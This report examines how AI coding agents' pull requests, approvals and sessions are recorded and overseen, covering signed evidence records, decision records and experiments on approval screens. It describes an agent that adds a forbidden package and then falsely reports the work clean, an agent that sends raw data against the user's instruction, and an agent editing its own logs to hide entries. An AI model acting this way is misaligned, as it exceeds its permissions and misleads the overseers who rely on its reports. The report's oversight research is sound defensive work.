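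Anthropic went further in November with Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix problems in them and approve some of them. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) says the approving agent follows a policy file that the team keeps in the repository. The policy might let Claude approve routine changes and send anything that affects payments to a person. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that, with the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging switched on, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement. By contrast, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* teaches a setup in which Claude's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a designated code owner must still approve it.

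Anthropic recommends that most customers start in a mode where the approving agent only observes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents to fix* quotes Anthropic's warning that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The company also reports that merges by its Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September, and that the share the team later reverted fell by over 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and the revert rate includes only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo.

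In one of Anthropic's own examples, a customer had misunderstood some documentation, and an agent opened a pull request to correct it. The automated review found no blocking issues. According to Help Net Security, "a documentation reviewer signed off", the approving agent passed the change, and it merged that evening. The account doesn't make clear whether the documentation reviewer was a person.

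### Mapping duties to records

Farrag and Saber tried to establish what records all this leaves. On 16 August 2026 they archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. The documents covered four coding tools (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin), the GitHub controls that act on their output, and 18 sets of terms and related policies from seven providers. Codex was not among the tools.

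The study divides a code change into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event, it examines who may act, who acted and under what name, who has to check, who bears the consequences, and what record remains. The first author made the classifications from the documents, using categories fixed in advance. A second person then repeated 25 of them without seeing the original answers.

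Farrag and Saber's main finding is that several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the agent's output, but none of the four tools keeps a record, at any of the nine events, that would show the user had done so. The tools record only that someone submitted a review or merged a change. The terms apply the duty to the agent's output as a whole, so a customer can't tell from them at which step in the workflow it applies.

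GitHub's audit log, an organisation-wide list of events, keeps an entry for each submitted review for 180 days. As documented, the entry has no field for the state of the review, so an approval looks the same as a review that only leaves a comment. If Ada's colleague approved pull request 412 in April, an auditor reading the log in June could see that the colleague had submitted a review but not whether it was an approval, and by November the entry would be gone.

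The pull request's review entries show that the colleague approved the change, so Farrag and Saber go too far in concluding that nobody could tell from the published record seven months later who endorsed it. They are right that nobody could tell why the colleague endorsed it, unless the colleague wrote down a reason.

The log can also record whether the actor was an AI agent. This matters for Cursor, whose agent can approve a pull request if it classifies the risk as below a limit the customer has set. The agent works through the account of the user who configured it or through a shared team account, and Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would mark such an approval as an agent's. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. This doesn't strictly contradict letting the agent approve pull requests, since a customer can delegate the evaluation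 and still be responsible for it, but the resulting approval doesn't show whether a person evaluated anything.

Tools are no more consistent in how they attribute the code itself. Copilot's commits list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies to review comments under the user's account, with a label in the text identifying their source. It also names the model in its commits by default, but users can switch this off. Cursor warns that GitHub may show a pull request as closed even though Cursor's merge queue has merged it.

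The study lists 18 ways of checking an agent's work, 15 of which hold up the work until the check takes place. Vendors describe 13 of those 15 as something a customer can turn on, turn off or have permission to bypass. For nine of the 15, Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting because no vendor states it consistently. A company therefore can't assume that a documented control is active in its own repositories. Four of the 15 apply only in a particular mode, such as plan mode, and excluding them would reduce the total to 11. Farrag and Saber wrote down the rule for counting these four after coding the data.

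Only GitHub promises to record reasons, and only when its automations sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests). It records why the agent took each supported action. The feature covers changes to an issue's attributes, such as who is assigned to it, and GitHub says that it doesn't extend to opening pull requests or pushing code. So an agent may have to record why it assigned a rate-limit ticket to someone, even though the person who approves the rate limit doesn't have to give a reason.

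The study is a preprint about documentation, so it can't show what teams do or whether missing records have harmed anyone. Its claims that something is undocumented need particular care because later readers refuted five of the eight they retested. The two coders agreed on 23 of 25 decisions, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Both disagreements concerned the same GitHub rule and led the first author to discover that a cited page had never downloaded. Both authors used Claude to prepare the work, which they disclose because its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies they examine. The audit-log finding is among the more dependable because anyone can check it against GitHub's list of fields.

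### What survives a session

A session log can fill some of these gaps. GitLab announced a dashboard, also in beta, that combines activity by its own agents and by Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. For a session with GitLab's agent, an investigator can see the developer's prompt, the model, the tools the agent called and the project it changed. The investigator can download what GitLab calls an "immutable copy", or the company can send the events to a separate security system.

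The separate system is probably the stronger protection. GitLab doesn't explain what would stop someone from altering a downloaded copy, but a second team with its own copy can compare the two. Outside tools are also covered only if someone has set up the capture software. By default, Codex keeps its reviewer's transcripts in a folder on the user's machine. They are useful for finding out why the reviewer refused something, but an auditor would have to trust that the user hadn't edited them.

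| Decision | Who decides | Is a reason kept? | For how long? | Who can alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex request to leave the sandbox | The user, or a reviewing agent if the user has chosen one | The reviewing agent gives a rationale, but the override steps ask the user for none | The transcript stays on the user's machine, with no stated period | The user, who controls the files |
| Claude Code permission prompt | The user, a standing rule or the auto-mode check | A standing rule contains none | Command rules are permanent, file-edit approvals end with the session, and transcripts last about 30 days | Anyone who can edit the settings file |
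| GitLab approval card | The user, under rules that administrators set | The card has no stated field for one | No stated period | GitLab calls the downloaded session copy immutable |
| GitHub pull request approval | A reviewer, or Copilot where an administrator allows it | Only if the reviewer writes one | 180 days in the audit log, with no stated limit for the pull request | New commits can dismiss the approval, depending on the settings |

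The retention periods make these logs risky to use as an archive. A company audited once a year would lose most of its Claude Code transcripts and about half the year's entries in GitHub's audit log unless it exported them. The company needs a record of actions as well as approvals because the action an agent executed can differ from the one a person approved, as *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* notes. Several groups have proposed record formats that would hold both.

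### When the tests come after the merge

Much of the evidence is usually ready before the merge, because the required checks run while the change is under review. Busy teams often add a merge queue, which tests each approved change together with those ahead of it.

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a post from October 2026, describes how the company outgrew this arrangement. Anthropic keeps most of its code in one very large repository. Merges there rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese trade-press account of the post. A merge queue has to lock the whole repository while it selects the next change, and Anthropic found that this doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. The company now concentrates on automated tests between merge and deployment, and Claude fixes the conflicts that result.

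At 30,000 merges a day, about 21 changes arrive every minute, so about 200 more would merge during a ten-minute test run. When a run fails, someone (or an agent) has to work out which change in a large batch caused the failure. A pass applies to the combined code and does not show that each change would have worked by itself.

Under Anthropic's arrangement, the test run on bf02510 that Ada's colleague relied on might not exist when pull request 412 is merged. The colleague could still judge whether 100 orders a minute was a sensible limit. @IT reports that the project's engineers now work in a similar way, reviewing the intent of each change instead of reading every line. The approval would then record a judgement about purpose, and evidence that the code works would have to come later, from another source.

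This makes the boundary before deployment much more important. To show that the live rate limit had passed its tests, the company would need a record of the exact version it deployed, the test results for that version, and the list of changes in it, with a link from each change to its approval. Anthropic's new system, Scion, should make the linking easier because it identifies stored content by a fingerprint of that content and never alters it. An approval that depended on a test is harder to handle. If the colleague wrote "provided the tests pass", something has to check that condition before deployment, since the merge has already gone through.

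Few companies merge on this scale, and Anthropic says that Scion is not a general replacement for Git. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes Anthropic as saying that seven people built Scion and several related tools in five months, which most companies could not easily copy. Anthropic still expects others to face similar problems within six to twelve months.

GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that code pushes on its platform rose by 50% over the past year, while automated pipelines, which run tests and deployments, rose by 40%. That is about 7% fewer pipelines per push. This may be an early sign of strain, but GitLab sells a product for this problem, and people may simply be pushing more often before they run anything. A company whose pushes are growing faster than its pipelines should still check whether its required tests finish before the merge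 and, if they don't, whether anyone looks at the results before the code goes live.

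## Designs for a structured evidence record

An auditor who starts from commit bf02510 in the autumn must find the records behind it and decide whether to trust them. GitHub has the approval and the test system has a log, but nothing connects the commit to the agent sessions that produced it, and someone could have altered a transcript since April. Several recent designs link such records to the change in a form that a program can search and check.

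### From a commit to its sessions

Kainan and Hershman's format, Agentic Process Evidence, starts with one log per session. The log must have an identifier, the name and version of the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools), and a timeline of events, each with its own identifier, kind and time. The model's name is optional, which is odd because one purpose of the format is to let a company find every change a compromised model or tool has touched.

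A separate collector, not the agent, writes this log, either by listening to events from the harness or by relaying the agent's calls to services. The collector should keep the logs and its signing key where the agent can't reach them, so that the agent can't edit the log to remove unfavorable entries.

When Ada commits her work, the collector writes a statement about that commit. The statement follows in-toto, a framework for recording the steps people take to build and ship software. An in-toto statement has a subject (what it describes), a type, and a set of claims about the subject. Here the subject is commit bf02510, and the claims cover the sessions, tools, people and result. The statement includes an address and a digest, or short fingerprint, for each session log. The collector signs the statement and uploads it and the logs to a registry.

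An auditor can then start from a commit and find the statement, then the logs. A security team can also look up a tool to find the sessions that used it and the commits those sessions affected. If someone later discovers that a version of the shop's route-listing tool was unsafe, the team can list the changes to re-examine.

Before a merge or a deployment, a gate outside the agent's control

1. looks up the statement for the commit,
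2. checks that an authorised signer signed it,
3. checks that its subject matches the commit that the gate obtained for itself,
4. fetches every log that the statement cites and recomputes its digest, and
5. compares the statement with the company's rules, for example that it must name a human reviewer.

The gate blocks the change if the statement is missing, the signature is invalid or a digest doesn't match. If the change breaks a rule, the company can set the gate to block it, raise an alert or send it to a person. A company can also have a language model read the logs and judge whether the agent followed rules written in ordinary prose. On GitHub, the gate has to report a failure when it finds no record, because GitHub accepts a "skipped" or "neutral" result for a required check.

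Another difficulty is that when a developer amends a commit or combines several into one, Git produces a commit with a new ID, and a statement about bf02510 no longer matches it. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend recording the commit that reaches the main branch. That works for a gate before deployment, but a gate before the merge needs a statement sooner. A team that combines commits as it merges would then have to produce a second statement or link the two IDs.

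The sample record stores its logs in a product made by JFrog, where Kainan and Hershman work. They report no system in operation, so it is unknown how often a collector would miss a session or the gate would delay a good change.

### The filled record for the rate limit

The sample statement for Ada's commit contains the following, with a few technical fields left out:

| Field | Mandatory? | Value for bf02510 |
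|---|---|---|
| Subject | Yes | The commit's address and digest |
| Result | Yes | COMPLETED |
| Owner | Yes | ada@myorg.com |
| Start and end times | Yes | 08:51:02 and 09:10:44 on 8 April 2026 |
| Harness, agent and model | Only the harness | Cursor 3.5.33, cursor-agent 1.0, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Session logs | For code development | Three logs, each with an address and a digest |
| Reviewers | Only when a developer works alongside the agent | ada@myorg.com |
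| Rules given to the agent | No | Development and architecture guidelines, each with a digest |
| Task | No | FIN-3678 |
| Intents | No | Token-bucket rate limiting on POST /api/orders |
| Summary | No | Three sessions produced the commit, ready for review |

No field records why an approver accepted the change. The intents describe what the change is for, and the summary describes how it came about. "COMPLETED" means the commit is ready for review, not that anyone has accepted it.

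A second sample record covers an automated review of the same commit. The review agent read the company's review rules and the diff, counted 42 new lines in one file, classified the change as "STANDARD" and approved it. It noted in its summary that a person still has to approve the merge. The four worked examples cover an agent coding alone, coding with a developer, reviewing code and handling a customer's case. None covers a person approving a merge, so Ada's colleague doesn't appear in any of them. A company could put the colleague's name and reason in the format's custom data section, but it would have to write its own rule to require them.

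The two sample records are also inconsistent with each other. The coding record puts the commit at 09:10:44, but the review agent was reading that commit's diff at 09:10:18. The session log's digest for rate_limit.py, taken just after the agent wrote the file, is the digest of an empty file, although the review counted 42 lines. Kainan and Hershman invented the example only to illustrate the format, and these are surely slips. In a real record, both would be good reasons to ask questions, and a program could find them without understanding the code. But the gate's basic checks would miss them, because every signature could be valid and every log could match its digest.

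### What digests and signatures establish

If an auditor recomputes the digest of Ada's first session log and it matches the value in the statement, the log is the same as when the collector took the digest, but it may still be inaccurate.

A valid signature shows who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Here the signer is the collector software, so the signature shows that the collector listed Ada under "reviewers", not that she looked at the code. It also doesn't prove that the recorded times are correct, because they come from the collector's clock. A company that wants stronger evidence of Ada's approval needs her own signature. Sigstore, an existing signing service, makes this easier by giving people short-lived keys tied to identities they already have. Her signature would still show only that someone used her key, not that she read the code.

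A signature also doesn't show that the record is complete. Suppose Ada ran a fourth session on a laptop without the collector. The statement would list only the other three sessions, and the gate would pass it. Kainan and Hershman insist that a missing session must not count as a pass, but the gate can detect only a missing statement, not a session omitted from one.

Anyone with sufficient access to the registry can delete a signed statement. The gate would detect a deletion before the merge, but a later one may go unnoticed until an auditor asks for the statement. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, propose an append-only ledger for their design, ProofWeave. Each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Someone could still remove the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact, so a second party should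 keep a copy of the latest digest.

### A record of the decision

The missing approval fits better into a design from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They worry that as agents make more changes, people lose track of which design choices still stand and who accepted them. Their remedy includes a separate record for each decision, which they write as

R = ⟨d, a, π, r, W, ρ⟩

The table fills in the six parts for the rate limit, again with some invented details:

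| Part | Meaning | For bf02510 |
|---|---|---|
| d, disposition | What the person decided | Accept the change |
| a, actor and authority | Who decided, and what entitled them to | Ada's colleague, as an owner of the ordering service |
| π, policy | The rule that governed the decision | Passing tests and one approval from someone other than the author |
| r, rationale | The reason | The limit would have stopped last week's burst of orders, and no customer went above 60 a minute in March |
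| W, waivers | Exceptions, with their scope and expiry | No traffic figures for Christmas, accepted for this limit until 1 November |
| ρ, provenance | Where the decision record came from | The colleague entered it personally while reviewing pull request 412 |

The agent's proposal is a separate record containing the change, the version it started from, the evidence, any conflicts and unanswered questions, and any waivers the agent requests. The agent can ask to go ahead without the Christmas figures, but it has permission only if the decision record includes that waiver. Keeping the two records separate makes it harder to mistake the agent's argument for the colleague's judgement, unless the colleague copied that argument into the decision record.

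The waiver is the most useful addition because it has an expiry date that a program can check. A sentence in a review comment is easy to forget. In the earlier example, the colleague had meant to look at the limit again in November, and nobody did. The prototype doesn't have this check yet, and three of the ten people who tried it asked for one.

Wang and colleagues reserve this much paperwork for changes that affect an interface other programs rely on, alter ownership or policy, involve a migration period, or depend on evidence that the diff doesn't show. The rate limit qualifies because customers' software will start getting refusals.

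Their prototype, Consensus Control, can enforce some of this. In a recorded review of a quiz app with 17 changed files, nobody had run the tests and three evidence requirements were unmet. The program disabled the approve button but still let the reviewer reject the change or ask for an update. It doesn't merge pull requests or deploy code, so a company would have to connect the program's decisions to GitHub's.

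Ten experienced researchers and developers used the prototype on their own projects for three days in August 2026. All ten agreed that it helped them judge evidence and check a change against its intent. None agreed that it reduced mental effort, and only four thought they decided faster. The same people also reviewed two written cases in each of three formats, from loose source fragments to a cross-linked ledger. They made the right decision every time. The fragments scored 18 out of 20 and the other formats 20, only because one participant took "adequate" evidence to mean adequate for rejecting the change. The cases were too easy to show whether structure helps, and a harder test would make people find the facts in real logs.

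### The rule in force at the time

The policy entry in the decision record matters because rules change. If the shop starts requiring two approvals for the ordering service in June, an auditor who looks up bf02510 in the autumn will find one approval where the current rule requires two. Unless the record shows the April rule, the colleague will seem to have broken the current one.

ProofWeave uses a program to create one signed entry when a control makes a decision. The entry contains what the agent intended and attempted, what the control decided, and a snapshot of the policy that applied. The snapshot should include any exception in force at the time, which matters on GitHub because administrators can be exempt from branch protection. A reviewer can later check the decision against the recorded policy and get a result of pass, fail or indeterminate. Missing or unsigned evidence gives an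 indeterminate result, so it can't count as a pass.

Agentic Process Evidence does some of this by keeping digests of the guidelines the agent received. Those guidelines tell the agent how to write code, but in the sample they don't include the rule about who may approve a merge.

The alternative is to match separate logs afterwards. Lupo and colleagues calculate that an investigator with 101 records of actions and 101 of control decisions might have to consider 10,201 possible pairs (101 × 101), compared with a single pair if the system had joined them at the time. This is a worst case. They concede that an index would speed up the search, and a shared commit ID would too. The source is a three-page conference poster. Its cost figures are all estimates, and it gives expected, not measured, results for the prototype's checks. The argument for saving the old rule doesn't depend on those figures.

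### Grading evidence by its source

A record may contain a test log, a colleague's comment and the agent's own summary, which don't deserve equal trust. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, grade each item by who or what stands behind it. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, and they designed the system to settle whether an agent has earned its payment. From weakest to strongest, the grades are

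- the agent's own report,
- a report that the agent has signed,
- a signed statement from a witness, or a receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result,
- an attestation from a specially protected machine, and
- a mathematical proof.

Witnesses and receipts share a level because they establish different things. A witness saw something happen, while a receipt shows that a system processed something.

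Evidence is only as reliable as the weakest source it has passed through. If Ada's agent copies a passing test log into its summary, the copy counts as the agent's own report, even if the original came from a protected machine. The colleague should therefore open the original log and link to it in the record. A verdict likewise takes the grade of the weakest evidence it relies on.

In the worked case, a company called Acme pays an agent $1,500 to fix a bug that charges customers twice. The agent may not add outside packages without permission. It fixes the bug and the tests pass, but it also adds a package called lodash.clonedeep. It then reports, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." The evidence includes

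- a test log signed by a protected machine,
- a signed comment from an Acme engineer, who counts as a witness,
- the agent's report, and
- the change to package.json, the file that lists the software's packages, which shows the new one.

Six checkers examine the work. A simple program compares package.json with the rule and finds the violation. A language model reads the agent's report and passes the work, but Acme requires evidence from a protected machine before it pays, so it disregards the model's verdict. Acme pays $1,300 and keeps $200 to cover removing the package.

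de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan present this as a success for grading, but most of the credit belongs to the simple program. It would have found the package whether or not anyone ignored the language model. The engineer also missed the package and passed the work, and that verdict counted in full because it rested on a diff from the protected machine. Grading can stop a weak source from passing as a strong one, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the strong one.

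Their experiment gives better support for keeping the original logs. In June 2026 they gave nine language models 180 invented cases. When the models had only an agent's report, the share of defective jobs they accepted ranged from 0% to 96.7%. Some cases came in pairs with identical wording, one honest and one false, and no model accepted the honest version more often than the false one. When a log from a protected machine listed the failing tests, every model caught every defect. RAILS never accepted defective work based on a report alone, but only because its rule rejects all such reports, including honest ones. Because the cases were synthetic and the judges were models, the result may not carry over to human reviewers.

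Some of the evidence for bf02510 is easy to grade. The agent's message that it had added the limiter belongs at the bottom, and the test log belongs near the top if it came from a protected machine. The March traffic figures are harder to place because they come from the shop's own monitoring, not an outside system. Inside one company, a better test is whether the agent, or the person whose decision is under review, could have altered the evidence. If neither could, the figures deserve more weight than anything the agent wrote about them.

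### Storage, secrets and surveillance

All of this means keeping more data about how people work. In *Tracybot*, a bachelor's project in Gothenburg, Khval, Albu and colleagues (2026) showed developers a tool that links AI-written code to the prompts behind it, and heard several objections. They held a focus group with seven people, improved the tool and then surveyed 24 people, most of them students. Both were convenience samples, and participants saw a presentation or screenshots instead of using the tool. The study helps identify what worries people, but it can't show how often those things happen.

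One participant worried that the stored history would make large repositories slow to copy, which automated pipelines do constantly. This is a fair objection to Tracybot, which keeps its history inside Git, but it applies less to a separate registry, which keeps the logs out of the repository. Lupo and colleagues estimate 0.79 MiB of raw records for a run of about a hundred actions. At that size, the London startup's 19 merges a day would add up to a little over 5 GiB a year, which is cheap to store. Real transcripts may be several times larger, since they can include whole files and long test outputs, but storage is still unlikely to stop a company from keeping them.

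Leaked secrets are a more serious problem. Kainan and Hershman want session logs to be as complete as possible, with every prompt, tool call and result, so a password that the agent reads could end up in the log. During testing, Khval and colleagues found that Tracybot could save sensitive files that the agent created, even when the project had excluded them. They changed it to keep the raw snapshots on the developer's machine and share only the snapshots of files in the commit. The filter they describe works on files, so it might not remove a password that someone typed into a prompt.

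ProofWeave leaves out raw prompts, full source files, credentials and complete model responses by default, and keeps digests and encrypted references. Lupo and colleagues estimate that this also cuts storage from 0.79 to 0.15 MiB. With any method, companies should remove secrets before the collector takes the digest, because a log edited later will no longer match the signed statement. If someone finds a password in the log afterwards, the company may have to delete the log and record who deleted it and why. The signed statement would remain, but nobody could check it against the log.

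A company can also remove too much from the record. Developers often discuss a plan with an agent and then type something like "go ahead". If the record contains only that last message, it shows that Ada agreed but not what she agreed to. Tracybot therefore groups the planning prompts with the one that starts the coding. Of the 24 people surveyed, 17 gave this grouping one of the top two marks on a six-point scale for clarity.

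Some focus group participants feared that managers would use the records to micromanage developers or rate their performance, and that developers might then hide their use of AI. This fear is reasonable, because the sample record for the rate limit includes Ada's email address and her start time to the millisecond, and the session log includes what she typed. An auditor needs little of this to judge whether 100 orders a minute was a sensible limit.

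A company could let staff read decision records freely but open transcripts only for a stated investigation, and it could log each time someone opens a transcript. Wang and colleagues also recommend access controls, limits on how long to keep records, and a way for people to challenge an entry. None of these studies tested whether such rules would reassure developers, but a company that wants honest reasons should decide who can read them before it starts collecting them.

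## Experiments on people who approve agent work

Most of these records serve people who review a decision afterward. The approver needs the same facts before deciding, and may spend only half a minute on them. A few experiments have tested what changes an approver's decision when other conditions stay the same. Most are small or use tasks other than merging code, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

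### Four ways to show a request

Some requests look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because the agent put raw rows in it several steps earlier.

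Code changes can have the same problem. A commit that changes one number in a settings file looks routine until the reviewer learns that an earlier commit made that number the limit on customers' orders.

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens:

- The plain prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt adds the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
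- The log adds the user's original instruction and a full list of events in time order.
- The ledger, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the log but arranges them around what approval would lead to.

The ledger shows the user's instruction word for word at the top. Below it, the file's history appears beside the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, the reviewer can read a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can also open the events that support the statement. The screen does not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the instruction.

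People may do better with the log than with the plain prompt simply because the log gives them more information. This wouldn't explain an advantage of the ledger over the log, because the log already shows that the agent selected raw rows, and the ledger only connects that event to the file and the pending transfer. Comparing the ledger with the log therefore mainly tests how much the arrangement of information matters, although the ledger software also draws a conclusion that readers of the log must draw themselves. The ledger changes the wording, layout and highlighting at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helps.

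The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, with 20 assigned to each screen. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
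| Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Confidence error (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

Participants approved 37 fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the plain prompt. They approved 27 fewer with the log than with the plain prompt, so most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The remaining 10 may have come from arranging those facts better.

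That benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes no effect.

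A rough calculation shows why the study could not settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 32.5% to 24.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, each screen would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758) ÷ (0.325 − 0.242)² ≈ 460

unsafe requests. The study had 120 per screen. Even 460 would be too few in practice, because the formula treats every decision as independent, and several decisions by the same person are not.

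### What the better screen costs

A screen could reduce unsafe approvals just by making people refuse everything, so approvals of legitimate requests matter too. Participants approved 103 legitimate requests with the ledger and 105 with the log. After adjustment, approval was 1.7 points lower with the ledger, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The ledger may therefore block no good work, or it may block a fair amount.

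Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which is presumably far more than a working team would see. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people decide at the same rates as in the study. With the plain prompt, they would approve five or six of the 10 and refuse about 80 legitimate requests. With the ledger, they would approve two or three and refuse about 140. The ledger would therefore add about 19 refusals of legitimate requests for each unsafe approval it prevented. That would be worthwhile if the requests involved customer data, but not if they involved a help page.

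The rates probably wouldn't stay the same. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, where people get used to clicking "approve", to become the main danger when violations are rare. The study lasted about 20 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how people behave after months of approving requests.

The median decision took 5.4 seconds less with the ledger than with the log. The interval, 0.1 to 11.0 seconds less, just excludes zero, and the result applies only to the scenarios in the study. The ledger and the log were about equally tiring, and both were much harder work than the plain prompt. People found the plain prompt quick and easy, but they approved more than half of the unsafe requests with it, so how easy an approval screen feels is a poor basis for choosing one.

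Participants also rated their confidence in their decisions. The confidence error in the table is a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log, which suggests that the tidy statement did more than reassure them. Their higher comprehension score with the ledger also suggests this, but the adjusted gain of 5.1 points has an interval from a loss of 4.1 to a gain of 14.8.

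### Where the ledger failed

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. A single statement may leave out too much when data has passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases. This sample is small, but approvers most need help with these cases.

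In the long workflows, which had 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. This group overlaps with the others, so it isn't separate evidence.

The study with people also assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. In real use, software would have to work out where each file came from. In a separate test without participants, the software behind the ledger flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as undetermined. When it misses a violation, the reviewer may see a clear and reassuring screen for a request that should not go ahead. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should show people wrong or incomplete statements to test whether they notice.

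For pull request 412, a similar statement might read: "This change will refuse orders from any customer who sends more than 100 a minute. The traffic figures cover only March." Ada's colleague could find both facts in the diff and the evidence record, but would have to put them together. The study doesn't show that such a statement would improve code review, though trying one takes little effort. The bigger result is that people approve fewer unsafe requests when they can see the original instruction and the history, which gives a team reason to put both beside the approve button.

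### Standing approvals with limits

An approver can read a request correctly and still approve too much. For example, Claude Code's saved rule for `npm test *` covers later commands that nobody has seen. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a program that lets people limit a standing approval when they give it. ConLeash works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools.

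Suppose an agent asks to search a company's sales folder for prices. The usual prompt offers "Allow once" or "Always allow", and "Always allow" lets the agent use the search tool anywhere it can reach. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as the current file or its folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home folder, ConLeash asks the user again.

Sixteen people carried out nine tasks involving files, a command line and messages. Six of the tasks compared ConLeash with the usual prompt. Each participant did three with each, and Li and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either.

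Participants chose a standing approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompt. Every standing approval in ConLeash was limited, for example to a particular folder or kind of action, while those in the usual prompt covered the whole tool. Because of these limits, ConLeash could let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls go ahead without asking again.

Before the tasks, only three of the 16 participants said that they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said that they used "Always allow" just to dismiss them. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.3% in the study. The participants may have taken more care than usual because they knew that researchers would look at their choices, in which case the experiment doesn't show how people normally use such a tool.

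Li and colleagues argue that the additional standing approvals made people safer, because any call outside the limit brings up a new prompt. But a new prompt helps only if people read it. It seems plausible that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the share of standing approvals doesn't measure how carefully they read. The study does show, in a sample from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, that people will use narrower limits when the prompt offers them.

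For the other three tasks, participants wrote their own rules in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 rules into limits it could enforce. The other three were too vague, for example "don't touch my photos". A person who writes an enforceable rule makes one considered decision in advance and doesn't have to notice the problem later while busy.

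### Labels, seniority and complicated code

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers say they demand more evidence for AI-written changes. It is less clear that an "AI" label changes their decisions.

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject as on GitHub. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. They also took account of whether the revision was correct.

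People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label, and no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Labels may still matter, but a company that marks code as AI-written shouldn't assume that people will check it more carefully. It would probably gain more by asking the agent for a simpler change or giving a complicated one to a second reviewer, though the experiment didn't test either.

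In a study at Microsoft, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a sentence stating whether the author had used AI and with the author's job title, either Level 1 engineer or principal engineer. The researchers randomly assigned these labels to the code.

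The AI sentence made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, but the author's job title did. Engineers gave identical code lower marks for quality, readability and security when it appeared to come from a junior colleague, and rated the author as less competent by about 0.18 standard deviations. The effect is small, and the title did not change the number of comments they left, but it is a reason to keep job titles off an approval screen. The effect may also matter when agents work through people's accounts, since an agent's code could benefit from the account owner's seniority.

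Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI accounted for the lower ratings, so the effect may fade as more people use the tools. But the Microsoft sentence described a person using AI as an aid, and reviewers might react differently to code from an agent working largely alone. Some participants may also have missed the sentence, which would make any effect harder to detect.

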